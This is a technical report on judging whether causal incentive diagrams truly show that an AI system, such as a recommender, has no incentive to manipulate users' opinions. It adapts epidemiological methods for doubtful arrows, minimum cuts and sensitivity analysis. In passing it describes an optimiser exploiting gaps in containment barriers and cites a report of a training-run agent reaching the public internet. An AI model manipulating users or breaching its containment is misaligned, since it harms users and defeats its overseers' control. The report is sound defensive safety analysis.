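Ferguson and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical study of whether parents' past drinking affects their children's drinking in adolescence. The study also adjusted for the adolescents' sex and their use of other substances, so the starting diagram shows both as causes of the parents' drinking. Neither can be a cause, because the parents' drinking came first. The reviewer reverses the arrow from substance use, since the parents' drinking could have affected it, and removes the arrow from sex, since the parents' drinking could not plausibly have affected that.

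Two of the protocol's checks make it too easy to delete arrows when the goal is a "no incentive" result. The plausibility check lets a reviewer delete an arrow because the effect seems unlikely, but in an incentive diagram such an arrow is still in doubt. The thought experiment compares averages, so a reviewer could delete an arrow whose effect raises the outcome for some people and lowers it equally for others. The soundness proof for control incentives requires the effect to be absent in every case. An analyst of an AI system should therefore ask whether changing the first variable could change the second for even one user, under any circumstances.

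An analyst can also use time order alone. According to *Directed Acyclic Graphs as Conceptual and Analytical Tools* (2025), an analyst with no other reliable knowledge can treat every variable as a possible cause of every later one. This avoids judgements of plausibility, but the analyst has to know when each variable took its value. That is hard for anything that keeps changing, such as a click model that retrains every night.

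The same paper points out another drawback of a saturated diagram, which is that nobody can check it against data. Such checks look for the statistical independence that missing arrows imply, and a saturated diagram implies none. Even when a diagram can be checked, passing is weak evidence that it is correct. Feeney, Hartwig and Davies (2025), in *How to use directed acyclic graphs*, note that several diagrams often fit the same data and that a limited sample may not reveal a real association. It is therefore easier to use data to show that an arrow was wrongly left out than to show that it should be missing.

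Few researchers seem to have adopted the full protocol. *Directed acyclic graphs in perioperative observational research* (2023) checks 19 studies of surgical patients against it. None cited the protocol or completed any step of the stage that joins every pair of variables, although 15 completed at least half the steps in the next two stages. *Constructing Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs) to Inform Tobacco Cessation Intervention Research* (2025) applies the protocol but takes its arrows from statistically significant results in earlier studies, so researchers again have to justify drawing an arrow rather than omitting one.

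### The case for leaving arrows out

In recent guidance for clinical researchers, Feeney and colleagues repeat the advice to assume an arrow unless there is a strong reason not to. But their method starts with only the exposure and the outcome and adds variables and arrows from there. Researchers then use a checklist to assess whether they have good reasons for what they omitted.

Their worked example shows that this can lead to the same result. A team is studying alcohol use disorder and death within five years, and its first diagram has no arrow from socioeconomic position to death. The team catches the error when it reviews the missing arrows and decides that this assumption is too strong, because socioeconomic position could easily affect mortality through variables not in the diagram.

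Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, gives the opposite advice, to draw only the paths that matter for the question at hand. He compares a causal diagram to a map of the Paris subway, which would be less useful if it showed every street. In two of his own diagrams, he omits an arrow from an earlier treatment to a later one, although he assumes the effect exists, because it is irrelevant to the problem he is analysing.

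Omitting arrows makes a diagram easier to read, but readers can no longer tell which missing arrows are claims about the world and which were left out for legibility. Bulbulia himself holds that a diagram's missing paths are assertions, as are the ones it shows. The verdict from an incentive diagram depends on which arrows are missing, so an analyst who omits some for legibility has to list them.

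For control incentives, an arrow matters only if the decision leads to its starting point and its end point leads to a utility node. This exact rule is derived here from the path test. The analyst can draw every doubtful arrow, run the test, and then remove the irrelevant arrows from the published figure without changing any verdict.

The order of these steps matters. In the recommender example, adding only the arrow from influenced opinions to the log changes nothing, because the log has no outgoing arrows. Adding only the arrow from the log to the click model also changes nothing, because no path leads from the posts to the log. Together, the two arrows complete a path from the posts through the users' opinions to the score, but an analyst who checked them one at a time would discard both as irrelevant.

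An analyst may also want to leave out an arrow because its effect seems negligible. *Directed Acyclic Graphs as Conceptual and Analytical Tools* offers some support for this. It acknowledges that a diagram based only on time order may contain effects so trivial that they might not exist, and it cites the statistician George Box's distinction between "tigers" and "mice" to argue for concentrating on the most important biases. This is often reasonable in epidemiology, because ignoring a tiny effect usually makes an estimate only slightly wrong.

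A tiny effect can determine what an optimiser chooses. Suppose two sets of posts would earn the same predicted clicks, except that one set changes users' opinions in a way that adds 0.001 to the score. Every optimal policy then chooses that set, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The incentive may be too weak to worry about, but the analyst needs numbers to show that, and deleting the arrow would rule out the incentive without measuring it.

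When experts disagree about an arrow, both guides recommend considering several diagrams, and Bulbulia recommends reporting them all. But one diagram that includes every disputed arrow is enough to show that none of the diagrams admits a control incentive, provided its arrows form no loop.

### Steps for an incentive diagram

The following steps adapt these practices to incentive diagrams. They are put together here and do not come from a published protocol.

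1. **Order the nodes in time.** Place them from left to right, with separate nodes for a variable that matters at more than one moment. If the order of two nodes is uncertain, mark them and test both orders.
2. **List every missing arrow that time order permits.** A diagram with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Subtract the arrows already drawn, and leave out any arrow that would start at a utility node.
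3. **Sort the list.** Write down the reason for each absence. Call the absence settled if it follows from a feature of the system that someone has checked, or from a test. Otherwise, call the arrow doubtful.
4. **Draw the doubtful arrows as dashed lines**, and explain the dashes in a key.
5. **Run the test** on the whole diagram, treating dashed arrows like solid ones. The exception is a doubtful information link, which needs testing both with and without the arrow.

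Step 2 is tedious, but it makes the analyst consider missing arrows that nobody deliberately left out. In step 3, an engineer's assurance isn't enough to establish that an arrow is absent, and neither is a judgement that the effect is implausible or small. If one well-informed person can describe a way for the effect to occur, the arrow is doubtful.

The dashed lines let a reader see two diagrams at once. The solid arrows alone show the system as its designers describe it, and all the arrows together include the effects the analyst has been unable to rule out. Bulbulia uses dashed arrows for something else, so the key is necessary.

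Drawing every questionable arrow can clutter the figure, but the clutter need not affect the analysis. The analyst can keep the full list of arrows in a table and run the tests by computer. Everitt and colleagues mention an open-source Python package for influence diagrams. For saturated diagrams, Tennant and colleagues suggest a shorthand symbol for arrows from one node to all later ones.

The steps consider only pairs of variables on the diagram. Tennant and colleagues recommend including relevant variables even when nobody can measure them, but only 53 of the 144 diagrams they reviewed included any such variables. For control incentives, omitting a variable does less harm than it might seem, because a route through it counts as a direct arrow, which step 2 already covers. But the analyst gets no result for the omitted variable without adding a node for it.

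### The recommender with its doubtful arrows drawn

The recommender example has six nodes, and so 15 pairs of nodes. Five arrows are certain, which leaves ten pairs for the analyst to sort. As before, D is the choice of posts, O the users' influenced opinions, L the log, C the click model and U the score.

| Missing arrow | Reason for leaving it out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| original opinions→D | the recommender observes nothing before it chooses | settled |
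| original opinions→U, O→U, L→U | the scoring code reads only the posts and the click model's output | settled |
| D→C | the posts can reach the click model only through the log or live features | settled |
| original opinions→L | none given | doubtful |
| O→L (a1), D→L (c) | the log comes from users who never saw the posts | doubtful |
| L→C (a2) | the model is frozen | doubtful |
| O→C (b) | the model takes no live user features | doubtful |

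The default rule also requires drawing the arrow from original opinions to the log. That arrow had no letter earlier because it can't affect a control verdict.

With every doubtful arrow drawn, the diagram contains ten of the 15 possible arrows. Three routes now lead from the posts to the score by way of the click model:

- D→O→C→U
- D→O→L→C→U
- D→L→C→U

The diagram therefore admits instrumental control incentives on influenced opinions, the log and the click model, and value of control for influenced opinions and the log. The designers' version admitted none of these.

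The diagram still admits no control incentive on original opinions and no response incentive on any variable. The second result holds because no arrow enters the decision, and the example treats that absence as settled. But the diagram no longer supports the result the designers most wanted, that the recommender gains nothing by changing its users' opinions. To recover that result, they would have to establish that some of the doubtful arrows are really absent.

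### Which absences a designer can settle

AI designers are better placed than epidemiologists to know the causal structure because they build much of the system in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues make this point and say that the problem that an analyst may not know the structure is "partially alleviated". *Directed Acyclic Graphs as Conceptual and Analytical Tools* also treats human-designed systems as a possible exception to the rule that people only partly understand real causal mechanisms.

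The reply is strongest for arrows into the decision node and the utility nodes, because the designers choose what the agent observes and write the code that computes its score. An analyst can check whether the score depends on the users' actual clicks by reading that code. Four of the five settled absences in the table are of this type.

It is weaker for everything between the decision and the score. No design choice by a university determines whether gender affects students' grades, and in the recommender example all four lettered arrows lead into the log or the click model. How far the designers could settle them depends on the reason for each omission:

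- **No live user features (b).** An analyst can read the list of the click model's inputs, but also has to know where each input comes from. A field for average session length, updated every hour, could carry a user's current opinions into the model.
- **A frozen model (a2).** Comparing the model's parameters before and after the recommender runs would show whether they had changed. The analyst would also have to check that the model doesn't look up anything in the log when it scores a post.
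- **A log from other users (a1 and c).** The designers can check which accounts the log includes, but they can't control whom those people talk to. If a user who saw the posts persuades a friend who didn't, and the friend's clicks enter the log, then a1 is present even though the logging software works exactly as intended.

Designers can list the inputs a trained model receives, but they often can't say which ones it has learned to ignore. The absence of an arrow is settled if the model never receives the variable, but doubtful if the model receives it and the designers merely believe the variable goes unused.

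Suppose the designers rule out only a2. The analyst removes that arrow and reruns the test. The log no longer leads to the score, so the diagram admits no control incentive on the log. The incentives on influenced opinions and the click model remain, because b still connects them.

Some arrows are missing only because a barrier keeps the agent's actions from reaching something they could otherwise affect. The counterfactual oracle described earlier is an example, since its answer could affect the world if someone read it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in a training run reached the public internet, even though the company had assumed in its safety case that the agent could not.

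A missing arrow that depends on a barrier is less secure than one that follows from the scoring code. If the code never reads a variable, there is no connection to reopen, but a barrier usually blocks an existing connection, which the agent may be able to unblock. The incentive analysis assumes an optimal policy, and such a policy will use any gap in the barrier that would raise the agent's utility. An analyst should therefore draw the arrow as doubtful unless someone has tested the barrier against a system at least as capable as the one in the diagram. Even then, the test covers only the attacks that the testers tried.

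Designers can sometimes rely on time order instead of a broad barrier. In the recommender example, they could save a copy of the click model, including everything it knows about the user, before the recommender chooses any posts. If the score always comes from that copy, the users' influenced opinions and the later log can't affect it, and the diagram admits no control incentive on the opinions, the log, or the click model. This still requires that nothing alters or replaces the saved copy, but the designers can check that each time the system computes a score. They no longer need to know what the users in the log have heard from their friends.

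## Stating a no-incentive result as conditional on listed absences

If an analyst draws every doubtful arrow, the recommender diagram admits a control incentive on the users' influenced opinions, the log and the click model. But the designers may be right that some of those arrows are absent. The analyst can instead leave those arrows out and list, with each no-incentive result, the absences it depends on. Readers then know what has to be true before they rely on the result.

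Listing every doubtful arrow would be safe but not very useful, because a particular verdict may depend on only one or two of them. The recommender has five doubtful arrows, and a larger system could have dozens.

### DAGWOOD's list of assumptions

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they report what a study assumes. *DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)* (Haber, Wood and colleagues, 2020) proposes an algorithm that picks out the assumptions that matter. It starts from the diagram that a study's analysis implies, which contains the exposure, the outcome and the variables the analysis adjusts for. For each pair of variables, the algorithm tries adding an arrow in each direction and a hidden common cause, one at a time. It keeps an addition only if the addition creates no loop and would change either which variables the researchers must adjust for or the number of causal routes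 from the exposure to the outcome.

Each addition that the algorithm keeps goes on a list, and the researchers have to argue that each one is negligible or impossible. Haber and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of proof, because the researchers start by treating their model as invalid and have to argue that it is valid.

The list depends on the method of analysis as well as on the diagram. One example uses an instrumental variable, which influences the exposure and must have no other connection to the outcome. A lottery for places on a treatment programme could serve as one. The algorithm lists a direct arrow from the instrument to the outcome and a hidden common cause of the two. It doesn't list a hidden common cause of the exposure and the outcome, because the instrumental-variable method can handle one, although it would bias an ordinary comparison of treated and untreated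 people.

The natural adaptation to incentive diagrams, which is new here, is to list a doubtful arrow if adding it would change the verdict on the variable in question. Each verdict gets its own list, because an arrow that matters for the log may not matter for the click model. To take an arrow off the list, the analyst now has to show that its effect is absent rather than negligible, because even a tiny effect can determine what an optimiser chooses.

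Haber and colleagues also separate the omitted routes that an analyst can name from those that nobody has thought of, and one item on their list can cover both. This distinction is worth copying because a missing arrow from influenced opinions to the click model rules out every leak between them, whether or not anyone has described it. An analyst who has ruled out only one described leak, such as an hourly field for session length, should say so.

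### Arrows that matter only in combination

The adapted rule tests arrows one at a time, which is a serious weakness. As before, D is the choice of posts, O the influenced opinions, L the log, C the click model and U the score. The doubtful arrows that can affect a control verdict are a1 (O→L), a2 (L→C), b (O→C) and c (D→L).

For influenced opinions, the rule keeps only b on the list, but a1 and a2 together also complete a path from the posts to the score. An analyst who established that b was absent would therefore report that the recommender has no incentive to change opinions, without checking for a1 and a2.

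The list is more misleading for the log. The diagram admits an incentive on the log if a2 is present along with either a1 or c. But adding any one arrow alone doesn't change the no-incentive result, so the list is empty and the result looks unconditional.

Repeating the procedure doesn't help with the log. Haber and colleagues suggest that a researcher can pick an item from the list, add it to the diagram and generate a new list, but there is no item to pick for the log. Their algorithm tries new arrows only one at a time, although it does combine changes when it reverses existing arrows, because reversing one arrow may create a loop unless a neighbouring arrow is reversed too.

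*Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets* (Taeb, Guo and Henckel, 2025) considers several missing arrows at once. In its example, a researcher wants to estimate the effect of one variable on another and can adjust for either or both of two earlier variables. All three choices are valid if the researcher's diagram is correct. The paper then considers every diagram that adds arrows or hidden common causes to the researcher's while respecting the time order, and checks which choices remain valid in each. Adjusting for both variables remains valid whenever adjusting for only one does, and it can remain valid after as many as five additions.

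That figure of five is a best case, because a single hidden common cause of the exposure and the outcome would invalidate every choice. A reader of a "no incentive" result needs the worst case, which is the smallest number of errors that could reverse the result.

The groups of arrows to look for are *overturning sets*. An overturning set is a group of doubtful arrows that would reverse a "no incentive" verdict if all of them were present, and that would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. The recommender has these:

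| Variable | Overturning sets |
|---|---|
| Influenced opinions (O) | {b}, {a1, a2} |
| Log (L) | {a1, a2}, {c, a2} |
| Click model (C) | {b}, {a1, a2}, {c, a2} |

Listing every overturning set is practical only for small diagrams. Suppose ten other nodes lie between D and X in time, every possible forward arrow among these twelve nodes is doubtful, and X certainly affects the score. Each of the ten nodes can be on a path or off it, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, paths from D to X, and the arrows on each path form a separate overturning set. For control incentives, an analyst can get the most useful information without listing these sets. The two calculations below do this by applying standard graph methods to the path test, an application that is new in this report.

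### The fewest wrong absences

An analyst can draw every doubtful arrow in the diagram, then give each doubtful arrow a weight of 1 and each certain arrow a weight of 0. The total weight of a path is then the number of doubtful arrows on it, which is the number of absences that would have to be wrong for the path to exist.

The cheapest path that would create a control incentive on X consists of the cheapest path from D to X followed by the cheapest path from X to a utility node:

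$$k(X) = \text{cost}(D \to X) + \text{cost}(X \to U)$$

k(X) is the smallest number of wrongly omitted arrows that could overturn the no-incentive result. If there are several utility nodes, U is the one that can be reached by adding the fewest arrows.

In an acyclic diagram, no arrow can lie on both halves of the path, so adding the totals for the two halves counts no arrow twice. Suppose an arrow from V to W lay on both. Because it is on the path from D to X, W is X or leads to X. Because it is also on the path from X to U, V is X or X leads to V. The arrows from X to V, then to W, then back to X would form a loop, which an acyclic diagram can't contain.

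The analyst can find these path weights by hand, working forwards in time from D. For each arrow into a node, the analyst adds the arrow's weight to the lowest total weight of reaching the node it comes from. The smallest of these sums is the lowest total weight of reaching the node from D. Working backwards from U in the same way gives the lowest total weight from each node to U.

| Variable | Cheapest path from D | Cheapest path to U | Fewest wrong absences |
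|---|---|---|---|
| O | D→O, cost 0 | O→C→U, cost 1 (b) | 1 |
| L | D→L, cost 1 (c), or D→O→L, cost 1 (a1) | L→C→U, cost 1 (a2) | 2 |
| C | D→O→C, cost 1 (b) | C→U, cost 0 | 1 |

A total of 0 means that the arrows not in doubt complete a path by themselves, so even the sparser diagram admits the incentive. If no path exists even with every doubtful arrow drawn, the no-incentive result doesn't depend on any of those arrows being absent. This is true of the users' original opinions, which were formed before the recommender chose any posts.

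A count of two is not always safer than a count of one. If two absences rest on one engineer's word, both could be wrong because that engineer misunderstood the system. The log's count of two is more reassuring. Overturning that verdict requires a2 and either a1 or c, and the designers' reason for leaving out a2 is separate from their reason for leaving out a1 and c, so both reasons would have to fail. A single absence with strong evidence may still be more secure than a pair with none, and comparing them requires probabilities, which a count does not supply.

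### The shortest sufficient list

The count shows how easily a verdict could fail. To guarantee the verdict, an analyst needs a *sufficient list of absences*, a set of doubtful arrows whose absence rules out the incentive whether or not the other doubtful arrows are present. The list must contain at least one arrow from every overturning set, or else every arrow in some overturning set could be present.

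For control incentives, the shortest such list comes from a *minimum cut*, the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no directed path between two nodes. Only doubtful arrows may be cut, because the certain ones are known to exist. The length of the shortest list is

$$m(X) = \min\{\text{cut}(D, X),\ \text{cut}(X, U)\}$$

A list of absent arrows guarantees the no-incentive result if and only if it rules out every directed path from D to X or every directed path from X to any utility node. If even one path of each kind remained, the two would join at X and the diagram would admit the incentive.

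| Variable | Smallest cut between D and X | Smallest cut between X and U | Shortest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | none, because D→O is certain | b with a1 or a2 | b with a1 or a2 |
| L | a1 and c | a2 | a2 |
| C | b and a2 | none, because C→U is certain | b and a2 |

Standard graph software computes minimum cuts quickly. The max-flow min-cut theorem makes it easy to confirm that a list is as short as possible, because the size of the smallest cut equals the largest number of paths that share no doubtful arrow. From influenced opinions to the score, O→C→U uses b, and O→L→C→U uses a1 and a2. These paths share only the certain arrow C→U, so no single absence can block both.

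The earlier example with ten nodes between D and X has 1,024 overturning sets, but the shortest list has only 11 entries. These are the arrow from D to X and the arrows from D to each of the ten nodes.

Finding such a list is much harder for some other questions. Akbari, Jamshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Effect Identification in Uncertain Causal Networks*, ask which arrows, with the smallest total weight, to remove so that researchers can work out a causal effect from observational data alone. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no fast method solves every case unless P equals NP. Their problem involves patterns of hidden common causes, whereas the control test involves only directed paths. But removing arrows from a diagram preserves both a valid formula for estimating the effect and a "no incentive" verdict on control.

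Akbari and colleagues give each arrow its own weight, and an analyst of incentives can do the same. If an arrow's weight is the number of hours it would take to establish that the arrow is absent, the minimum cut is the list of absences that takes the least time to check. For influenced opinions, the list must include b and either a1 or a2. Checking a2 is much easier because it involves only the click model, whereas a1 also depends on whom the users talk to.

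The pair b and a2 also covers the other two variables, because it is the shortest list for the click model and a2 alone is enough for the log. The designers could therefore secure all three verdicts by establishing these two absences, without investigating whom their users talk to. In general, an analyst can cover several variables by combining their shortest lists, although a shorter combined list may exist.

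Neither calculation works for the other three incentives, whose tests also depend on what the agent observes. An analyst can still state a conditional verdict for them, but has to find the conditions by testing combinations of arrows. Some conditions may require an arrow to be present. In the weather example, the diagram admits no response incentive on the forecast only if Mr Jones observes the weather itself, which a list of absences would leave out.

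### Three verdicts with their conditions

The following wording shows how the recommender's results could appear in a report.

> All three verdicts assume that the scoring code reads only the posts and the click model's output, that the recommender observes nothing before it chooses, and that the posts can reach the click model only through the log or live features. If nothing in the log reaches the click model (a2 absent), the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on the log. If users' current opinions also reach the click model only through the log (b absent), the diagram admits no such incentive on influenced opinions or the click model either. The grounds for a2's absence are that the designers say the model is frozen, but nobody has compared its parameters before and after a run or checked whether it reads the log. The grounds for b's absence are that the designers say the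 model takes no live user features, but nobody has traced the source of each input. If b is present, the verdicts on influenced opinions and the click model fail. If a2 is present, the verdict on the log still holds provided that neither the posts nor influenced opinions affect the log (c and a1 both absent). If a2 is present and b is absent, the verdict on the click model holds under the same condition, and the verdict on influenced opinions holds provided that influenced opinions do not affect the log (a1 absent).

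Each entry states what would happen if one of its conditions were false. Otherwise, a reader who learned that the click model retrains every night might conclude that the no-incentive result for opinions no longer holds, although b and a1 would still be enough to support it. Retraining would weaken the result for the click model more, because that result would then need three absences.

The wording also separates the condition, which is what must be true, from the reasons for believing it. If someone traces the click model's inputs and finds nothing that could carry current opinions, the analyst rewrites the grounds for b and moves b to the settled absences in the opening paragraph.

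### Conditions that get lost

Readers may remember a conditional verdict but forget the condition. This has already happened, in a way, with the published recommender result. The text of the original papers includes the requirement that predicted clicks exclude the effect of changed opinions, but the diagram doesn't show it.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that the diagram alone doesn't show how the designers obtained the click model. Kenton and colleagues argue that if the designers trained it in the usual way, on past users' clicks, the "no incentive" conclusion fails. They assume that the original paper meant something else, and Everitt is a co-author of both papers.

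The entries above put the condition before the verdict in the same sentence, so anyone who quotes the verdict alone has to leave out part of the sentence. A figure can show the listed arrows as dashed lines, and a summary table can have a column for conditions. Where the condition won't fit, as in a headline or one-word rating, the analyst should give the verdict from the diagram with every doubtful arrow drawn, which is "admits" for all three variables in the example.

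The lists could also turn into boilerplate. Haber and colleagues quote Lesko and colleagues' warning that "reciting identification assumptions like catechism or an incantation does not make them true". The risk is realistic, because few of the health studies that Tennant and colleagues reviewed cited evidence about particular arrows.

Haber and colleagues also expect some researchers to find the full list overwhelming. They reply that the assumptions were already in the diagram and that the list only makes them visible. This is a fair reply to someone who would rather not see the assumptions, but a long list is still hard to read. For control incentives, the shortest sufficient list is easier to read because it omits arrows that cannot affect the verdict and arrows that matter only if a listed absence is wrong. Requiring specific grounds also makes boilerplate easier to spot, because a statement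 like "The designers say that the model is frozen, but nobody has checked" is hard to reuse in a report on a different system.

If even the shortest list of absences that supports a "no incentive" verdict has 30 entries, and nobody has checked any of them, the verdict is correct as a conditional statement but gives readers almost no reason to believe that the incentive is absent. The analyst should then report that the diagram does not settle the question.

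### Variables inside an arrow

A list of absent arrows covers only the nodes on the diagram. An omitted variable does not change the results for those nodes, but it may be one the designers should have asked about.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman make this criticism in *Counterfactual control incentives*, under the heading "The implicit variables are important". They imagine a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to sell them expensive items. A player at first knows that a longsword and a flashy, more expensive mace are equally good, but comes to overrate the mace after losing to an opponent who wields one. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designers score the system on the purchases it predicts from each player's original ranking of the weapons. The diagram then admits no control incentive on the changed ranking.

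The match also teaches the player how to fight with a mace. That skill does not appear on the diagram, because it is part of the arrow from the choice of opponent to the predicted purchase. The system's data includes players who overrate the mace and have some skill with it, and players who do not overrate it and lack the skill. It includes no players with the skill and the original ranking, so it cannot show whether the overrating or the skill leads to the purchase. If the system's model attributes purchases to skill, putting the original ranking back into the calculation changes nothing, and the system keeps matching players against opponents with maces.

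Adding a node for skill would not have changed the result for the ranking, because splitting an arrow in two keeps every existing path and creates no new connection between the old nodes. But it would have shown that the diagram admits an incentive on skill, since a path would run from the choice of opponent through skill to the predicted purchase. For each arrow that is certain, the analyst can therefore ask what the effect passes through, and add a node for anything about people that the designers would not want the system to exploit.

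In the recommender, the arrow from the posts to the score is not a concern, because the scoring code reads only the posts and nothing about the user. The click model's node, however, includes trained parameters that depend on earlier users, who do not appear on the diagram.

Holtman's panda example, whose probabilities I use here, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the designers trained the click model on earlier users who were given runs of five panda posts. Of every 100 such users, 40 clicked all five posts, and 60 left after seeing the first without clicking it. The log contains 200 clicks on 260 displayed posts, a click rate of 77%, compared with 50% for cat posts. If the model uses one click rate per topic, it predicts about 2.4 clicks for a run of five panda posts and 0.97 for a run of five cat posts, so the recommender shows pandas.

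All four lettered arrows are absent in this case. The model is frozen, it takes no live features, and nothing the current user does can affect it. It is correct to conclude that the diagram admits no control incentive on this user's opinions. But the recommender chooses the same posts as one that gets clicks by changing opinions, because the training data already contain the effect of changed opinions.

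Kenton and colleagues describe the general problem using *mechanisms*, the rules that determine how each variable depends on its parents. An ordinary diagram has no arrows between mechanisms. Here, the rule for how people's opinions change has shaped the rule the click model uses to predict clicks. If people stopped warming to pandas, a newly trained model would make different predictions and the recommender would choose different posts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests can be trusted only when no mechanism except the agent's policy depends on another.

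A conditional verdict also needs a condition that isn't about an arrow. The entry on influenced opinions should state that the verdict depends on the designers having trained the click model on data that exclude the effect of changed opinions, and should give reasons to believe they did.

### When the diagram has the wrong agent

The tests also assume that the decision and utility nodes are correctly identified. Kenton and colleagues show that identifying them correctly depends partly on which variables the analyst includes. For example, if the true utility is missing from the diagram, their method for finding agents labels that utility's parents as utilities instead.

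The main example is an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each available action, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The action changes the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility depends only on accuracy and is highest when its prediction matches the reward.

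Paul Christiano had questioned incentive diagrams because of a plausible but mistaken diagram of this system, in which the critic is the only agent and the action is an ordinary variable. That diagram has no directed path from the critic's predictions to the state, so it admits no control incentive on the state or the reward. Yet the system as a whole is clearly trying to influence both. Drawing the actor as the only agent also fails, because its utility is a prediction that the state does not affect.

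*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) explains where the incentive comes from, using a small version with two actions and two states. The numbers below are this report's own illustration. Suppose action 0 leads to the good state 20% of the time and action 1 leads to it 70% of the time, and a reward follows 90% of the time in the good state and 10% in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts a reward of 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If the two actions swapped their effects on the state, the critic's predictions would swap too, and the actor would switch to action 0. Together, the actor and critic always choose the action that makes the good state more likely, although neither has the reward as its utility.

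Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a simpler diagram describes this system correctly. It leaves out the critic and has one agent. The agent's action affects the state, and the state affects the reward, which is the agent's utility. The simpler model predicts the same action as the detailed one no matter how the state and reward behave. Its diagram admits a control incentive on the state.

A list of doubtful arrows might have caught the mistake. An analyst might well have listed an arrow from the critic's predictions to the action, since the actor follows those predictions. Drawing it completes a path from the critic through the action, the state and the reward to the critic's utility, so the diagram admits the incentive. But the diagram is still misleading about the danger, because a critic rewarded for accuracy would favor predictable states, whereas the actual system favors rewarding ones.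 This analysis of the extra arrow is original to this report.

Merging the parts into one agent is not always right either. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents share a utility function that gives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 otherwise. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by changing alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both. An analyst who is unsure whether to merge two components can test both diagrams and report "admits" if either diagram admits the incentive. Testing both is a precaution suggested in this report, and both diagrams could still be wrong.

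The recommender can have the same structure as an actor-critic system. The click model predicts clicks, and the recommender chooses the posts with the most predicted clicks. Suppose the designers score each round of posts with a copy of the click model saved before the round, then retrain the model on the actual clicks. Within a round, the detailed diagram admits no control incentive on the users' opinions. But over many rounds, the click model learns which posts earn clicks by changing opinions, and the recommender follows its predictions. The simpler diagram, which leaves out the click model, does admit a control incentive on the users' opinions, because the posts affect opinions, opinions affect actual clicks, and actual clicks are the utility.

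## Measuring how strong a missing influence would have to be

A conditional verdict applies only if the listed arrows are completely absent, and an analyst may suspect that one of them is present but weak. In the recommender example, a caching fault might pass users' current opinions to the click model for one user in fifty. Arrow b, from influenced opinions to the click model, would then exist, so a verdict that assumes its absence would not apply. The analyst can still ask how strong the influence would have to be before it changed what the recommender does.

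Statisticians call this kind of calculation a sensitivity analysis. They developed it mainly for hidden common causes, and only part of it applies to missing arrows.

### From smoking to the E-value

A study by Hammond and Horn found that smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, in which case smoking itself could be harmless. Nobody could rule out such a gene. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated how strong its influence would have to be to explain the difference in risk.

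If smoking has no effect, a gene that is twice as common among smokers as among non-smokers can at most double smokers' relative risk, however dangerous the gene is. To account for a risk ratio of 10.73, the gene would have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers. According to the paper's summary, which Milo Schield reproduces, nobody had found or suggested such a factor. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) calls the paper a deathblow to Fisher's hypothesis.

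Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, showed that even this understates what the gene would have to do. Let r be how many times more common the hidden factor is among exposed people, and let s be how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. The factor can inflate the observed risk ratio by at most

$$\frac{r \times s}{r + s - 1}$$

If r and s are both 10.73, this comes to 5.63, so smoking must still multiply the risk by at least 1.91. To explain away an observed risk ratio RR completely, r and s (if they are equal) must each reach

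$$RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$$

Epidemiologists call this number the E-value. For smoking it is 20.95.

*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* pairs the E-value with another common statistic, Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value, which measures a hidden factor's strength by the share of variation it explains after a study has adjusted for everything it measured. If the robustness value is 10%, a hidden factor that explains 10% of the remaining variation in both the exposure and the outcome could bring the estimate to zero. According to *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026), a factor that explains less than 10% of the variation in one would have to explain more than 10% in the other.

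Neither statistic helps with a control verdict, because hidden common causes don't affect that verdict. We can still argue as Cornfield did, by calculating how strong the unknown influence would have to be and then judging whether an influence that strong is plausible. The calculation doesn't establish plausibility. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that users of such methods usually have to judge directly how large a bias could be.

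### Letting an arrow exist for part of the population

Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, applies the same reasoning to missing arrows, known in causal inference as exclusion restrictions. The method starts from an initial model with no arrow from X to Y and a relaxed model that adds only that arrow. The parameter θ is the largest share of the population for whom the arrow may exist, so θ = 0 gives the initial model and θ = 1 gives the relaxed one.

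To make this precise, Duarte sorts people by how Y would respond to X. If both variables are either 0 or 1 and nothing else on the diagram affects Y, there are four types of people:

- those for whom Y is 0 whatever X is
- those for whom Y is 1 whatever X is
- those for whom Y copies X
- those for whom Y is the opposite of X

Without the arrow, only the two types with a constant Y can exist. With it, all four can, subject to the limit

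$$P(Y \text{ copies } X) + P(Y \text{ is the opposite of } X) \le \theta$$

Effects in opposite directions add up in this sum instead of cancelling out. That suits an incentive diagram, where a missing arrow means no effect on anyone.

Duarte draws the relaxation as a *sensitivity graph*, which is the relaxed diagram with one extra node, a binary switch S that has an arrow into Y. Y can respond directly to X only when S is 1, and even then it doesn't have to. The probability that S is 1 is at most θ. An analyst who sets θ to 0.05 therefore allows for the possibility that anywhere from 0% to 5% of people are affected.

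For each θ, the method searches all divisions of the population into types that would reproduce the observed data, and finds the smallest and largest causal effect among them. These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that narrowing them would require more data or assumptions. If the computer search stops early, the bounds are still valid but may be wider than necessary. A larger θ allows every division that a smaller one does, so the bounds can only widen or stay the same as θ grows. Duarte's robustness value is the smallest θ at which the bounds no longer show whether the effect is positive or negative. Cinelli and Hazlett's statistic has the same name, but Duarte's measures a share of the population.

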